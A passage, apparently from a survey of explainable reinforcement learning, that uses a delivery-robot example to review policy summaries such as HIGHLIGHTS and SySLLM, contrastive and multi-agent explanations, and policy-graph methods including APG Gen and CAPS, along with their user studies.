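| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the decoded directions influence what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly selected examples. The method also depends on guessing which facts to look for, which is easier on a grid with simple rules than in a busy office. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

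A probe of this kind could show the agent's goal before the agent moves, but not why its plan is better than another or whether the plan will succeed.

### Errors over longer horizons

Predictions become less reliable as they extend further into the future. If a model predicts each step with 95 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, it will get four consecutive steps right 81 per cent of the time, but twenty only 36 per cent of the time. Real errors are often not independent, because an early mistake can take the simulation into states that were absent from the model's training data, where it makes more mistakes. Other errors are harmless, because several routes may lead to the same dock. The accuracy of a single prediction is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a long explanation, and developers need to check predictions as far ahead as the explanation extends.

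Even a perfect forecast would not show what the agent had learned to expect. Suppose the delivery robot's charger breaks after training. A simulation that included the fault would show the robot returning to the dock and trying to charge again and again, because its policy depends only on its state, which never changes. The belief map from training would still show a charge followed by a delivery. The person waiting for the parcel needs the simulation to know what will happen, but an engineer would need the map to understand why the robot went to a broken charger.

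## Summaries of whole behaviour in clips and words

A simulation or a belief map can help explain why the delivery robot turned back this morning, but an office deciding whether to let the robot work unsupervised needs to know how it behaves in general. A decision tree may contain that information, but few people could absorb one with hundreds of nodes. A summary makes the policy manageable by leaving most of it out. Amir and colleagues see summaries as a complement to explanations of single decisions. A summary can consist of video clips, text, or a list of differences from a policy that people already know.

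### Choosing the clips

The simplest way to learn how an agent behaves is to watch recordings of it, but most of the footage is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm, which has the same name as the paper, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state by

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

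the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. For an agent that always takes the best action, this equals the weight that VIPER uses when it picks examples for a decision tree.

The program runs the agent in simulation, calculates I for every state, and keeps a fixed number of clips. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the collection, the new state's clip replaces the old one. In the experiments, Amir and Amir kept five clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the important one, to give viewers context.

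Suppose every run of the delivery robot starts in the hall with a parcel and a low battery. The robot turns back, charges, and makes the delivery. Trying to charge in the hall, where there is no charger, just wastes a step, as does driving back at the dock. With the values from earlier, the four states of the run have these scores:

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
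| Hall, low battery | Turn back, 7.29 | Drive on, 4 | 3.29 |
| Dock, low battery | Charge, 8.10 | Leave, 6.56 | 1.54 |
| Dock, full battery | Leave, 9 | Waste a step, 8.10 | 0.90 |
| Hall, full battery | Drive on, 10 | Turn back, 8.10 | 1.90 |

If there is room for two clips and we ignore the algorithm's minimum gap between them, the program starts with the turn in the hall and the charge at the dock. Later in the run, the hall with a full battery scores 1.90 and replaces the charge. In the next run, another low-battery turn scores 3.29 and replaces the full-battery clip, so the viewer sees two clips of the same turn.

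A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds a diversity rule. It compares each new state only with the most similar state in the collection and replaces that state if the new one is more important. In this example, we can measure similarity by the number of features two states share. The hall with a full battery is most similar to the hall with a low battery, which has a higher score, so the program rejects the full-battery state. It also rejects the second low-battery turn, which is no more important than the first. The final summary shows the turn and the charge, which is much more useful to someone who wonders why the robot turned.

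### What the clips leave out

Suppose that 95 runs in 100 start with a full battery and go straight to the delivery point. The basic version would still show two clips of the low-battery turn, and a viewer might conclude that the robot turns round on most runs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably keep one clip of the turn and one of an ordinary delivery, which would make the two look equally common. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a summary should convey how likely each state is, because people may give too much weight to a single event.

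*TREX* describes a method that takes ordinary behaviour into account. The method cuts recorded behaviour into overlapping segments of 20 steps and groups similar ones. It then trains one imitation of the agent on all the segments, trains others with one group left out each time, and compares the rewards they earn. For a running robot with separate rewards for speed and saving energy, this might show that long leaps raise the speed reward but lower the energy reward. If an imitation does worse on every objective, however, the cause may simply be poorer training data.

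HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong in the states that people most need to see. For example, the robot that learned to turn back at red doors instead of on a low battery values turning back beside a red door at 7.29 and driving on at 4, a gap of 3.29. Beside a plain door, it values driving on at 10 and turning back at 8.10 even when its battery is low, a gap of only 1.90. The basic algorithm would choose two clips of the robot sensibly turning back beside a red door. It would leave out the clip where the robot passes a plain door on a low battery and risks running flat. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if the others did not share the fault.

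Another weakness is that the score depends on the worst action, which a competent agent would never take. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, but that doesn't always help. In the hall with a low battery, the robot's second-best action is to waste a step, which is worth 6.56. The importance of the turn falls to 0.73, the lowest of the four states, because the new measure leaves out the dangerous option.

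*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that important states are not necessarily the states a policy aims for. In the table, the dock with a full battery has the lowest score, even though the purpose of the turn is to reach it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* goes beyond importance to show an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that its criteria include how often the agent visits a state, how decisive it is there, and whether the state is better or worse than those around it. They add that clips suit visual tasks but not agents such as personal assistants.

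### Clips compared with saliency maps

Amir and Amir tested their clips with three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better player.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested the diversity rule. The rule made no significant difference to the two easier comparisons, but when people compared the two weakest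 agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with it as with the basic version. Many participants mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. HIGHLIGHTS clips can evidently show failures too, although *Interestingness Elements* describes them as representative of an agent's best performance.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, examined whether people benefit more from well-chosen clips or from saliency maps laid over them. They trained three neural networks to play Pac-Man. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers then divided 133 people into four groups:

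| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random, so mostly common states | 33 people | 34 people |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 33 people | 33 people |

Participants watched five clips of each agent, described its strategy in writing, and selected up to three objects that seemed most important to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them.

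The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at selecting the right objects than people who saw random clips, and were more satisfied with the explanation. Among people without maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. The maps made no significant difference to any of the results, though the group with both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps tended to write the best descriptions, and maps seemed to help people with random clips choose between agents.

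Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Huber and colleagues note that judging agents by the maps takes an extra step of reasoning, from what affects one move to how the agent plays over time. Moving maps are also hard to follow, so still images might have worked better.

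Maps helped people notice that the agent used Pac-Man's own position, while clips were better for identifying goals such as power pills. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a similar division between two kinds of local explanation. People who saw saliency maps were better at noticing that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward parts.

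Huber and colleagues' results are also relevant to experiments that test only local explanations. Researchers in those experiments still have to choose which decisions to explain, and that choice may affect what people learn as much as the explanations do.

### Having a language model write the summary

People who watch clips have to work out the strategy for themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, give that job to a language model. Their method, SySLLM, works as follows:

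1. Run the agent many times and use fixed rules to describe each observation and action in words.
2. Give the language model these descriptions, an account of the task and instructions for the summary. If the record is too long, summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries.
3. Generate several candidate summaries and use another model to represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers.
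4. Average the lists, rank the candidates by their distance from the average, and keep the one in the middle of the ranking. The aim is a summary that is neither too general nor too specific.

They tried this on nine agents, seven in small grid worlds and two in Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving. In one grid world, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. According to its summary, an agent that could see only a 3 × 3 area followed the wall on its right and turned when it met an obstacle.

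To check SySLLM's summaries, the researchers had six graduate students with reinforcement-learning experience watch two minutes of video for each agent they assessed and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims. Recall was the share of the students' claims that also appeared in SySLLM's summaries, and precision was the share of SySLLM's claims that the students supported. A partial match counted as half.

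Average recall was 0.840 and average precision 0.839. Admoni and colleagues describe both as consistently above 0.8, but recall was 0.687 for one agent and precision was 0.769 for another. They also describe invented claims as rare. In one example, every student who assessed an agent rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls in its path and beside it. But at a precision of 0.84, a summary with ten claims loses credit for about 1.6 of them on average.

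A more basic problem is that the students might be wrong, because they inferred the policy from behaviour, as the language model did. If they had watched the delivery robot in the training building, they and the model might have agreed that it turns back because its battery is low, when it is actually responding to red doors.

Admoni and colleagues also compare some claims with performance figures, but these checks are weak. For example, they support the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door by noting that it succeeded in 93 per cent of runs. An agent could succeed that often in other ways, and counting its turns directly would be a better test. The summary for a Crafter agent that chose every action at random attributes the agent's failures to poor understanding and a failure to learn from mistakes, which makes random behaviour sound like a bad strategy.

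### Acting on the text

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They turn the text into rules and use those rules to perform the task, so the explanation becomes a surrogate agent.

Their program first converts each measurement into a level, such as "low" or "high". It then groups states by the action the agent took, finds the conditions that the frequent states in each group share, and inserts those conditions into a sentence template. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some information. When the same condition appears under several actions, the rules generally give the action the agent took most often when that condition held.

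Hayes and Shah's method, used for comparison, produced no explanation for two of the four tasks. It looks for a formula that covers every state in which the agent took a given action. On those two tasks, at least one action occurred with every possible combination of levels, so there was no condition to report. The newer program avoids this by ignoring rare states.

Its rules worked on some tasks but not on others. In pole balancing, they matched about 73 per cent of the agent's recorded actions but earned only 17 per cent of the highest score for the task. A few wrong moves at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, rules with five levels matched 92 per cent of the actions and reached the top in some runs.

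The fourth task, tilting the antennas of mobile phone masts, shows why one measure is not enough. One set of rules matched 80 per cent of the agent's actions and earned an average reward of 0.505 per step. Another set matched only 70 per cent but earned 0.544, close to the agent's own 0.554. The first set describes the agent better, but the second would be the better replacement for it. The first set also had about 20 conditions, each of which can combine five measurements, so it would be hard to read.

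### Describing only the differences

A description can be much shorter if people already know a similar policy. Suppose staff are used to an old robot that always drives straight to the delivery point. They might need only one sentence about the new one: "It does the same as the old robot, except that it goes back to charge when its battery is low." Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, define this kind of global contrastive description as

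e(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π₀(s), and "same as before" otherwise

where π₀ is the familiar policy. They compared it with a complete description that makes no reference to π₀.

Participants first memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze. They then used decision trees, some complete and some contrastive, to predict where another agent would move from a marked square. The small trees had four or five leaves and the large ones nine or ten. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions, so the results come only from the 51 who coped best with the format.

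Contrastive trees never did significantly better than complete trees. People answered faster with the complete tree when it was smaller, and also when both trees were large. When the contrastive tree was smaller, there was no significant difference in speed. Accuracy in that case was 92 per cent with the contrastive tree and 84 per cent with the complete one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The extra effort of remembering the familiar policy may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree.

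This is a fair warning against assuming that shorter is easier, but the experiment didn't test the most promising use of contrast. Its policies were random, and its largest trees had ten leaves. After a software update, a robot might have hundreds of rules, only three of them new, and staff would know the old behaviour from months of experience. Contrast may also be more useful for choosing between agents. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir in which people chose the better of two agents more effectively from a summary of their differences than from two separate summaries.

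### Summarising a team

Several robots that act separately are harder to summarise, because each robot's log records the order of its own tasks but not always whether they came before or after other robots' tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) represents this uncertainty with a Hasse diagram, where an arrow from one task to another means the first must come earlier.

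Suppose one robot opens a fire door and then helps carry a desk, while another delivers a parcel and then helps with the same desk. The diagram has arrows to the desk from both the door and the parcel, but none between the door and the parcel, since either could come first. The desk is labelled with both robots. To build the diagram, a program adds each robot's tasks in order, merges shared tasks, and removes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

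Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves the order of every robot's tasks and omits none of them, but the proof covers only one run. In a simulated rescue mission with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The diagrams averaged eight nodes, compared with 534 for a set of graphs, one per agent, adapted from a method called CAPS. Much of that difference arose because the set of graphs covered all 100 runs, while each diagram covered only one.

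The diagrams are also used to answer questions in words. If someone asks when two robots will complete a task, the answer separates conditions that must hold from those that may matter because their order is uncertain. This is more accurate than presenting every condition as certain, but the list of possible conditions can become very long. For one warehouse task, the program found no conditions that must hold and 153 that may matter.

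### Preferring an explanation and understanding the agent

People's ratings of these explanations often poorly predicted how much the explanations helped them. The table compares ratings with performance in three experiments.

| Explanations compared | People | Ratings | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SySLLM text and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 192 | Text higher on every scale; 75.5 per cent preferred it | No significant difference in matching a summary to the right agent |
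| Team diagrams and separate graphs | 20 | Diagrams slightly higher for completeness, with no other significant difference | 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with diagrams, 3.10 with graphs |
| Team answers with and without uncertain conditions | 21 | Answers with uncertain conditions higher on all seven scales | Significantly more correct answers with uncertain conditions |

In the first experiment, which used the task with the key and the door, participants read or watched a summary and then tried to identify the agent it described from three short videos. An earlier version of the paper, *From Actions to Words* (2025), reports odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 for the three agents, where 1 means no difference between text and clips. None differed significantly from 1, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either format. For the agent with the 3 × 3 view, participants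 who read the text were significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate.

Their comments suggest they had this preference because the text saved them the trouble of interpreting the agent's behaviour. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so its explanation was a guess, and participants may have trusted the model's interpretation more than it deserved.

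People performed better with the team diagrams but didn't like them much more than the separate graphs. Boggess and colleagues think participants may have been used to the flowchart layout of the separate graphs. Those graphs could mislead, because they highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately, and the team might rarely carry out those sequences together.

These experiments also measured different kinds of understanding. Someone can choose the better of two Pac-Man players, or recognise an agent in a video, without being able to predict the agent's next move. Narayanan and colleagues tested prediction directly, as did the experiment on team answers. Neither used clips, so the evidence for HIGHLIGHTS mainly concerns judging and comparing agents. An office could use clips to choose the better of two robots without knowing what that robot would do at a plain door with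 a low battery.

In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose better agents when shown HIGHLIGHTS summaries than when shown random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people judge a short summary to be sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

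## How a policy graph is built and questioned

Video clips can show the delivery robot turning back on a low battery, but a policy graph also shows how often it does so. The graph groups the agent's states into a limited number of nodes and joins them with arrows, called edges. Each edge represents an action and gives the observed probability that the agent takes it and arrives at the next node.

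Most of this work goes back to Hayes and Shah's 2017 system for robots that describe their own policies. They built it for hand-written controllers as well as learned ones, and wanted non-experts to be able to use it to diagnose a robot's faults. A research group in Barcelona has since extended the method to video games and cars, and other researchers have developed programs that choose the nodes automatically.

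### From recorded behaviour to a graph

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, reproduced Hayes and Shah's approach on the pole-balancing task CartPole. The state there consists of four numbers, for the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. They built each graph in four steps:

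1. Choose predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a state. For example, "the pole is falling left" is true when the pole leans left and is turning further left, and "the cart is far left" is true at a position of −2 or less.
2. Run the trained agent and record each state, the agent's action and the next state. Climent and colleagues recorded 2,000 games for each agent, with up to 200 steps per game.
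3. Use a function called a discretiser to turn each recorded state into a set of predicate values. All states with the same values become one node.
4. For each node, count how often the agent took each action and where it arrived.

The probability on an edge is then

P(a, n′ | n) = N(n, a, n′) / N(n)

where N(n, a, n′) is the number of recorded moves from node n to node n′ by action a, and N(n) is the number of all recorded moves from n. The probabilities on the edges leaving a node add up to 1. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a policy graph contains two models, since

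P(a, n′ | n) = P(a | n) × P(n′ | n, a)

P(a | n) describes the agent's choices, and P(n′ | n, a) describes how the environment responds to them.

Building the graph requires no access to the agent's network or its reward function. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source library that can build a graph from a table of recorded moves. An office that leases its delivery robot could therefore build a graph from the robot's log.

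### A graph of the delivery robot

Suppose the log records the robot's position in metres, its battery percentage and whether it has a parcel. The discretiser labels a battery below 20 per cent as low and any other as full. The log entry "14 metres from the dock, battery 17 per cent, parcel on board" becomes the node "hall, low battery, parcel".

The log covers seven runs and 20 moves, all with a parcel on board. In four runs, the robot starts in the hall with a low battery. Twice it turns back, charges and makes the delivery. Once it turns back but leaves the dock without charging, so it has to turn back again before it finally charges and delivers. In the fourth of these runs it drives straight on and reaches the delivery point. The other three runs start with a full battery, two at the dock and one in the hall, and the robot drives forward until it delivers. Counting the moves gives this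 graph:

| Node | Action | Next node | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, low battery | Back | Dock, low battery | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Hall, low battery | Forward | Delivered | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| Dock, low battery | Charge | Dock, full battery | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Dock, low battery | Forward | Hall, low battery | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Dock, full battery | Forward | Hall, full battery | 5 of 5 | 1 |
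| Hall, full battery | Forward | Delivered | 6 of 6 | 1 |

With so few moves, the probabilities are only rough estimates. A robot that really turns back nine times in ten could easily turn back four times in five in a log this short. The edge for driving on with a low battery is more misleading. In the graph it leads only to a delivery, but the battery actually runs flat one time in five. In a much longer log, that action would have two edges, with about four deliveries for every flat battery.

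### Choosing the predicates

Anyone who builds a policy graph by hand has to decide which differences between states matter. In CartPole, the game ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees. Climent and colleagues' predicates put a pole falling left at 1 degree in the same node as one falling left at 11 degrees, if the cart predicates also match. They started with ten predicates. After an agent that acted from the graph kept failing, they added two for a leaning pole that is neither falling nor recovering.

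*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more systematic approach to a closely related problem, choosing the human-readable concepts on which an agent acts. It looks for concepts that merge states only if their action values under the best possible policy are nearly identical. This would rule out merging the delivery robot's two hall nodes, because driving forward from the hall is worth 4 on a low battery and 10 on a full one. The battery therefore has to remain a predicate.

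This criterion suits an agent that has to act well, but it could remove the predicate needed to explain a faulty agent. The colour of a door does not affect which action is best, so the criterion would probably exclude "beside a red door". But someone trying to explain why a robot wrongly turns back at red doors would need that predicate.

### Greedy and stochastic graphs

The table above describes a stochastic graph, which keeps every recorded action with its probability. A greedy graph keeps only the most common action at each node. In a greedy graph of the robot, the robot always turns back from the hall on a low battery and always charges at the dock. The greedy graph is easier to read and leaves out what may be occasional mistakes. But a staff member who has just seen the robot drive on with a low battery would not find that behaviour in the graph.

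A greedy graph can also badly misrepresent the agent if a predicate is missing. Without the battery predicate, the robot's graph would have only two nodes where it acts. The robot drove forward on seven of its eleven moves in the hall and six of its nine at the dock, so the greedy graph would show it always driving forward and never charging. The stochastic graph would still include the turns and the charges, with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.33, but they would look random.

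Probabilities like these arise either because the agent chooses at random or because it responds consistently to something the predicates leave out. The graph alone can't show which, so an engineer who finds a node with evenly split actions should look at the original states before concluding that the agent is unpredictable.

### Answering the three standard questions

People can use a policy graph to answer three questions, each with its own search procedure. The simplest is "What will the robot do in this state?" The program finds the node for that state and reports its most common action. In the hall with a low battery, the robot turns back, and a stochastic graph also shows that it did this in 80 per cent of recorded cases.

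The same question can cover several nodes, such as every state with a low battery. Pooling the counts from the dock and the hall gives nine moves, of which 44 per cent are turning back, 33 per cent charging and 22 per cent driving forward. These figures are correct but not very helpful, because they don't show that the robot turns back only in the hall and charges only at the dock. A better answer would list the two places separately.

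To answer "When does the robot drive forward?", the program searches in the opposite direction, from action to nodes. It returns every node where driving forward is the most common action, which are the dock and the hall, both with a full battery. It can shorten this list to "when the battery is full", since both nodes share that predicate. The answer leaves out the two occasions when the robot drove forward on a low battery, because another action was more common in those nodes.

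Shortening the list is harder in a large graph. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) report in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* that Hayes and Shah used the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. Its memory use and running time grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

The third question is "Why didn't the robot do something else?" Suppose a member of staff asks why the robot didn't drive forward when it was in the hall with a low battery. The program collects the nodes similar to that one, keeps those where driving forward is the most common action, and reports how their predicates differ. If nodes may differ in only one predicate, the candidates are the dock with a low battery and the hall with a full one. The robot usually charges at the dock, so only the hall with a full battery is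 left, and the program answers that the robot would probably have driven forward if its battery had been full.

### States that are missing from the graph

Climent and colleagues found that their agents did not reach every possible state during recording, so they made the program search for similar nodes when someone asks about a state that isn't in the graph. One simple way to measure similarity is to count the predicates whose values differ. If the most similar node is close enough, the program uses that node's action probabilities. Otherwise, the graph provides no evidence about what the agent would do.

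The delivery robot's log contains no moves without a parcel. If someone asks what the robot does in the hall with a low battery and no parcel, the nearest node is the hall with a low battery and a parcel, so the answer is that it turns back. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes the parcel makes no difference, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the robot turns back only when carrying one.

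Counting differences also treats all predicates as equally important. If the robot is at the dock with a full battery and no parcel, the nearest node is the dock with a full battery and a parcel. The program would then predict that the robot heads to the delivery point, even though it has no parcel to deliver. An explanation that relies on a similar node should therefore name that node, so that the reader can judge whether the comparison makes sense.

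### Why a "why not" answer isn't causal

The answer "because the battery was low" comes from comparing recorded states. It doesn't show that the low battery caused the robot's behavior, because nobody changed the battery level and watched what the robot did.

Suppose that, in the log, the battery was always low when the robot passed a red door in the hall and full when it passed a plain one. A robot that responds only to doors could make the same 20 moves, which would produce the same graph and the same answer about the battery. Adding a predicate for red doors would not show whether the robot responds to the battery or the door. The two hall nodes would then differ in both, so the program would either find no node within one difference or, with a looser limit, report both differences. To find out which one matters, an engineer would have to put the robot beside a red door when its battery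 is full, or find such a case in a longer log.

The answer also doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had driven on. The edge for that action doesn't help, because the robot drove on from the hall with a low battery only once, and it delivered the parcel in one move. Turning back took at least four moves, so the recorded outcomes make it look like a mistake. Krajna and colleagues' warning about predictors tied to a single policy applies here, because a policy graph contains little or no evidence about actions the agent rarely or never takes.

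### Choosing nodes by their value

Hand-written predicates take time and may reflect their author's assumptions. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm called APG Gen form the nodes. It needs recorded moves, the policy and the value function V. The states must consist of yes-or-no features, and the policy must be deterministic. The algorithm works as follows:

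1. Discard any recorded move in which the agent acted differently from its final policy. Moves recorded during training often include such actions.
2. Put the remaining states into separate sets according to the agent's action.
3. In each set, calculate how strongly each feature affects the value.
4. Find the set with the most important feature and split it in two, according to whether that feature is present. Repeat until no feature's importance exceeds a limit, ε.
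5. Make each final set a node, and count the moves between nodes to get the probabilities.

The importance of feature f in a set of states c is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. A feature is important if it makes a large difference to the value and the set contains plenty of states of both kinds. The sign shows the direction of the effect, and the algorithm ignores it when it decides where to split.

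For the delivery robot, the algorithm discards the two moves forward on a low battery. The set for driving forward then contains five moves from the dock, where the value is 9, and six from the hall, where it is 10. The importance of location is 1 × √(5/11 × 6/11), or about 0.5. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. For this robot, that gap is 0.73, in the hall with a low battery. The importance of location is below this threshold, so the algorithm doesn't split the set. The final graph has one node for turning back, one for charging and one for driving forward.

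This graph is compact, but merging the dock and the hall creates an error. Five of the eleven forward moves lead from the merged node back to itself, and six lead to a delivery. According to the graph, a fully charged robot therefore has a 55 per cent chance of delivering on its next move, wherever it is. The actual chance is zero at the dock and 100 per cent in the hall. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that averaging over a node causes such errors. A lower ε would separate the two places.

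Another weakness of using the value function is that two states can have the same value and still lead to different places, as in Yau and colleagues' example of a path that forks towards two equal rewards. APG Gen may merge such states if the agent takes the same action in both. Topin and Veloso chose the value function because it is usually available after training and already summarises expected future reward, but they note that the algorithm would also work with other measures.

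The algorithm's worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of recorded moves and quadratically with the number of features, |F|. Each split fixes one feature, so a recorded move can go through at most |F| splits. After each split, the program recalculates the importance of up to |F| features.

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on an invented manufacturing task in which an agent makes items that require other items as ingredients. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 possible states. Using moves from only a tenth of the non-terminal states, APG Gen identified which features matter to the agent's decision in a given state with more than 93 per cent accuracy. With moves from four-fifths of those states, accuracy rose to 98.7 per cent.

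The graphs could also predict actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when an action always had the same result, and became gradually less accurate over longer horizons when ingredients were lost at random. Topin and Veloso also varied the size of the task from 32 states to more than a billion. The number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states doubled with each new item.

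These are good results, but the task suits the method unusually well. The task's features are already binary and meaningful, and many states differ only in items that no longer matter. If the input were camera images, someone would first have to define suitable features, which would reintroduce much of the work of choosing predicates.

### Clustering first and describing afterwards

*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) creates nodes automatically and adds descriptions in words. It first collects fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, then forms clusters with a decision tree trained to separate the recorded data from artificial points scattered evenly among them. Regions with many real points become clusters, and cutting the tree at a higher level gives fewer of them.

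To choose the level l, CAPS minimises

ζ(C_l) + average H(c) + α|C_l|

C_l is the set of clusters at that level, and |C_l| is their number. The parameter α sets the penalty for a large graph. H(c) measures how mixed the agent's actions are in cluster c, and is zero if the agent always does the same thing there. The score ζ measures how well the graph's transitions fit the value function. For each cluster, it takes the squared difference between the average value of the cluster's states and γ times the average value of the clusters that follow.

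The published formula for ζ leaves out the reward the agent earns on the step itself. For the delivery robot, the hall with a full battery has a value of 10, but the delivery that follows ends the run and so has a value of 0. The formula would give that node an error of 10² = 100, even though its transition is exactly right. The score is more reliable for steps that earn no reward.

CAPS adds the descriptions last. The user supplies predicates and groups those that can't be true together, such as "at the dock" and "in the hall". A predicate becomes part of a cluster's description if it holds in a large enough share of the cluster's states. CAPS joins two predicates with "and" if they come from different groups and are strongly correlated in the cluster, and otherwise with "or".

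CAPS produces a description even when the states in a cluster have nothing in common. In one CartPole cluster, for example, Hayes and Shah's method produced no description because it requires a predicate to hold in every state. CAPS described the pole as standing up and the cart as on the left or in the middle, moving left or right. With so many alternatives, the description is rather vague and doesn't show which combinations occurred.

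Because CAPS forms the clusters before using the predicates, a poor choice of predicates can't make the transitions less accurate. But it may merge states that a person would want to keep apart, an objection Saulières raises to automatic methods of shrinking graphs. In a graph built from predicates, every node at least has an exact definition.

### How well people understood the CAPS graphs

McCalmone and colleagues tested their graphs on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must roll back and forth to get up a hill. They compared them with graphs from Topin and Veloso's method and from a 2016 method by Zahavy and colleagues, which illustrates its nodes with pictures. Online workers saw a picture of the car with one of the three graphs, or with no graph. Those with a graph first had to find the node that matched the picture. After learning which node was correct, they predicted the car's next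 action.

| Graph | People | Right node (%) | Right action (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3 | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42 | 47 | 16 |
| CAPS | 46 | 78 | 87 | 70 |

The CAPS graphs were significantly better than both alternatives. McCalmone and colleagues report a larger difference in their summary, 80 per cent against 10, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer.

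People without a graph did much worse than if they had guessed among the car's three actions. They probably expected the car to accelerate towards the goal, which is the obvious strategy but doesn't work. People with Topin and Veloso's graph did about as well as if they had guessed. Neither comparison graph had descriptions in words, so the experiment is strong evidence that people need labelled nodes, but it doesn't show whether clustering produces better nodes than the other methods do. A fairer test of the clustering would add the same kind of text to all three graphs.

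In the 2023 extension, Liu and colleagues label each node with the expected number of steps to the end of the task and the probability of failure. A separate neural network estimates the probability of failure, so this part of the explanation depends on another model that people cannot interpret. The program also highlights critical nodes, where the agent strongly prefers one action. Users can ask what would happen if the agent took a different action there. The program forces that action, lets the agent continue with its own policy, and reports the new values for both measures.

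This is a better basis for a "why not" answer than a comparison of similar nodes, because the program changes the action and records the result. For the delivery robot, it could show that driving on with a low battery fails one time in five, even if the log contained no such failure. But the method requires a simulator, which someone with only a log doesn't have.

Liu and colleagues invited students to try the system and rate how confident they were that they understood the agent. Afterwards, 21 of 44 people were more confident about the Mountain Car agent and 8 were less so. On a simpler grid task, confidence rose for 15 of 51 people and fell for 10. In their abstract, they report that 68.2 per cent became more confident, which doesn't match either result. The study had no comparison group, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

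### Cars and language-model agents

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from 830 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded urban drives. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has 40 frames. The data contain no named actions, so the paper uses thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering to label manoeuvres such as braking or turning left. It describes the state with eleven features, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead.

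These features allow 122,880 combinations, but the recordings contain only about 33,000 frames. Many of the combinations are impossible or rare on real roads, but the graph must still have many gaps. Montese and colleagues tried several discretisers and kept the number of states manageable so that new observations would usually match an existing node.

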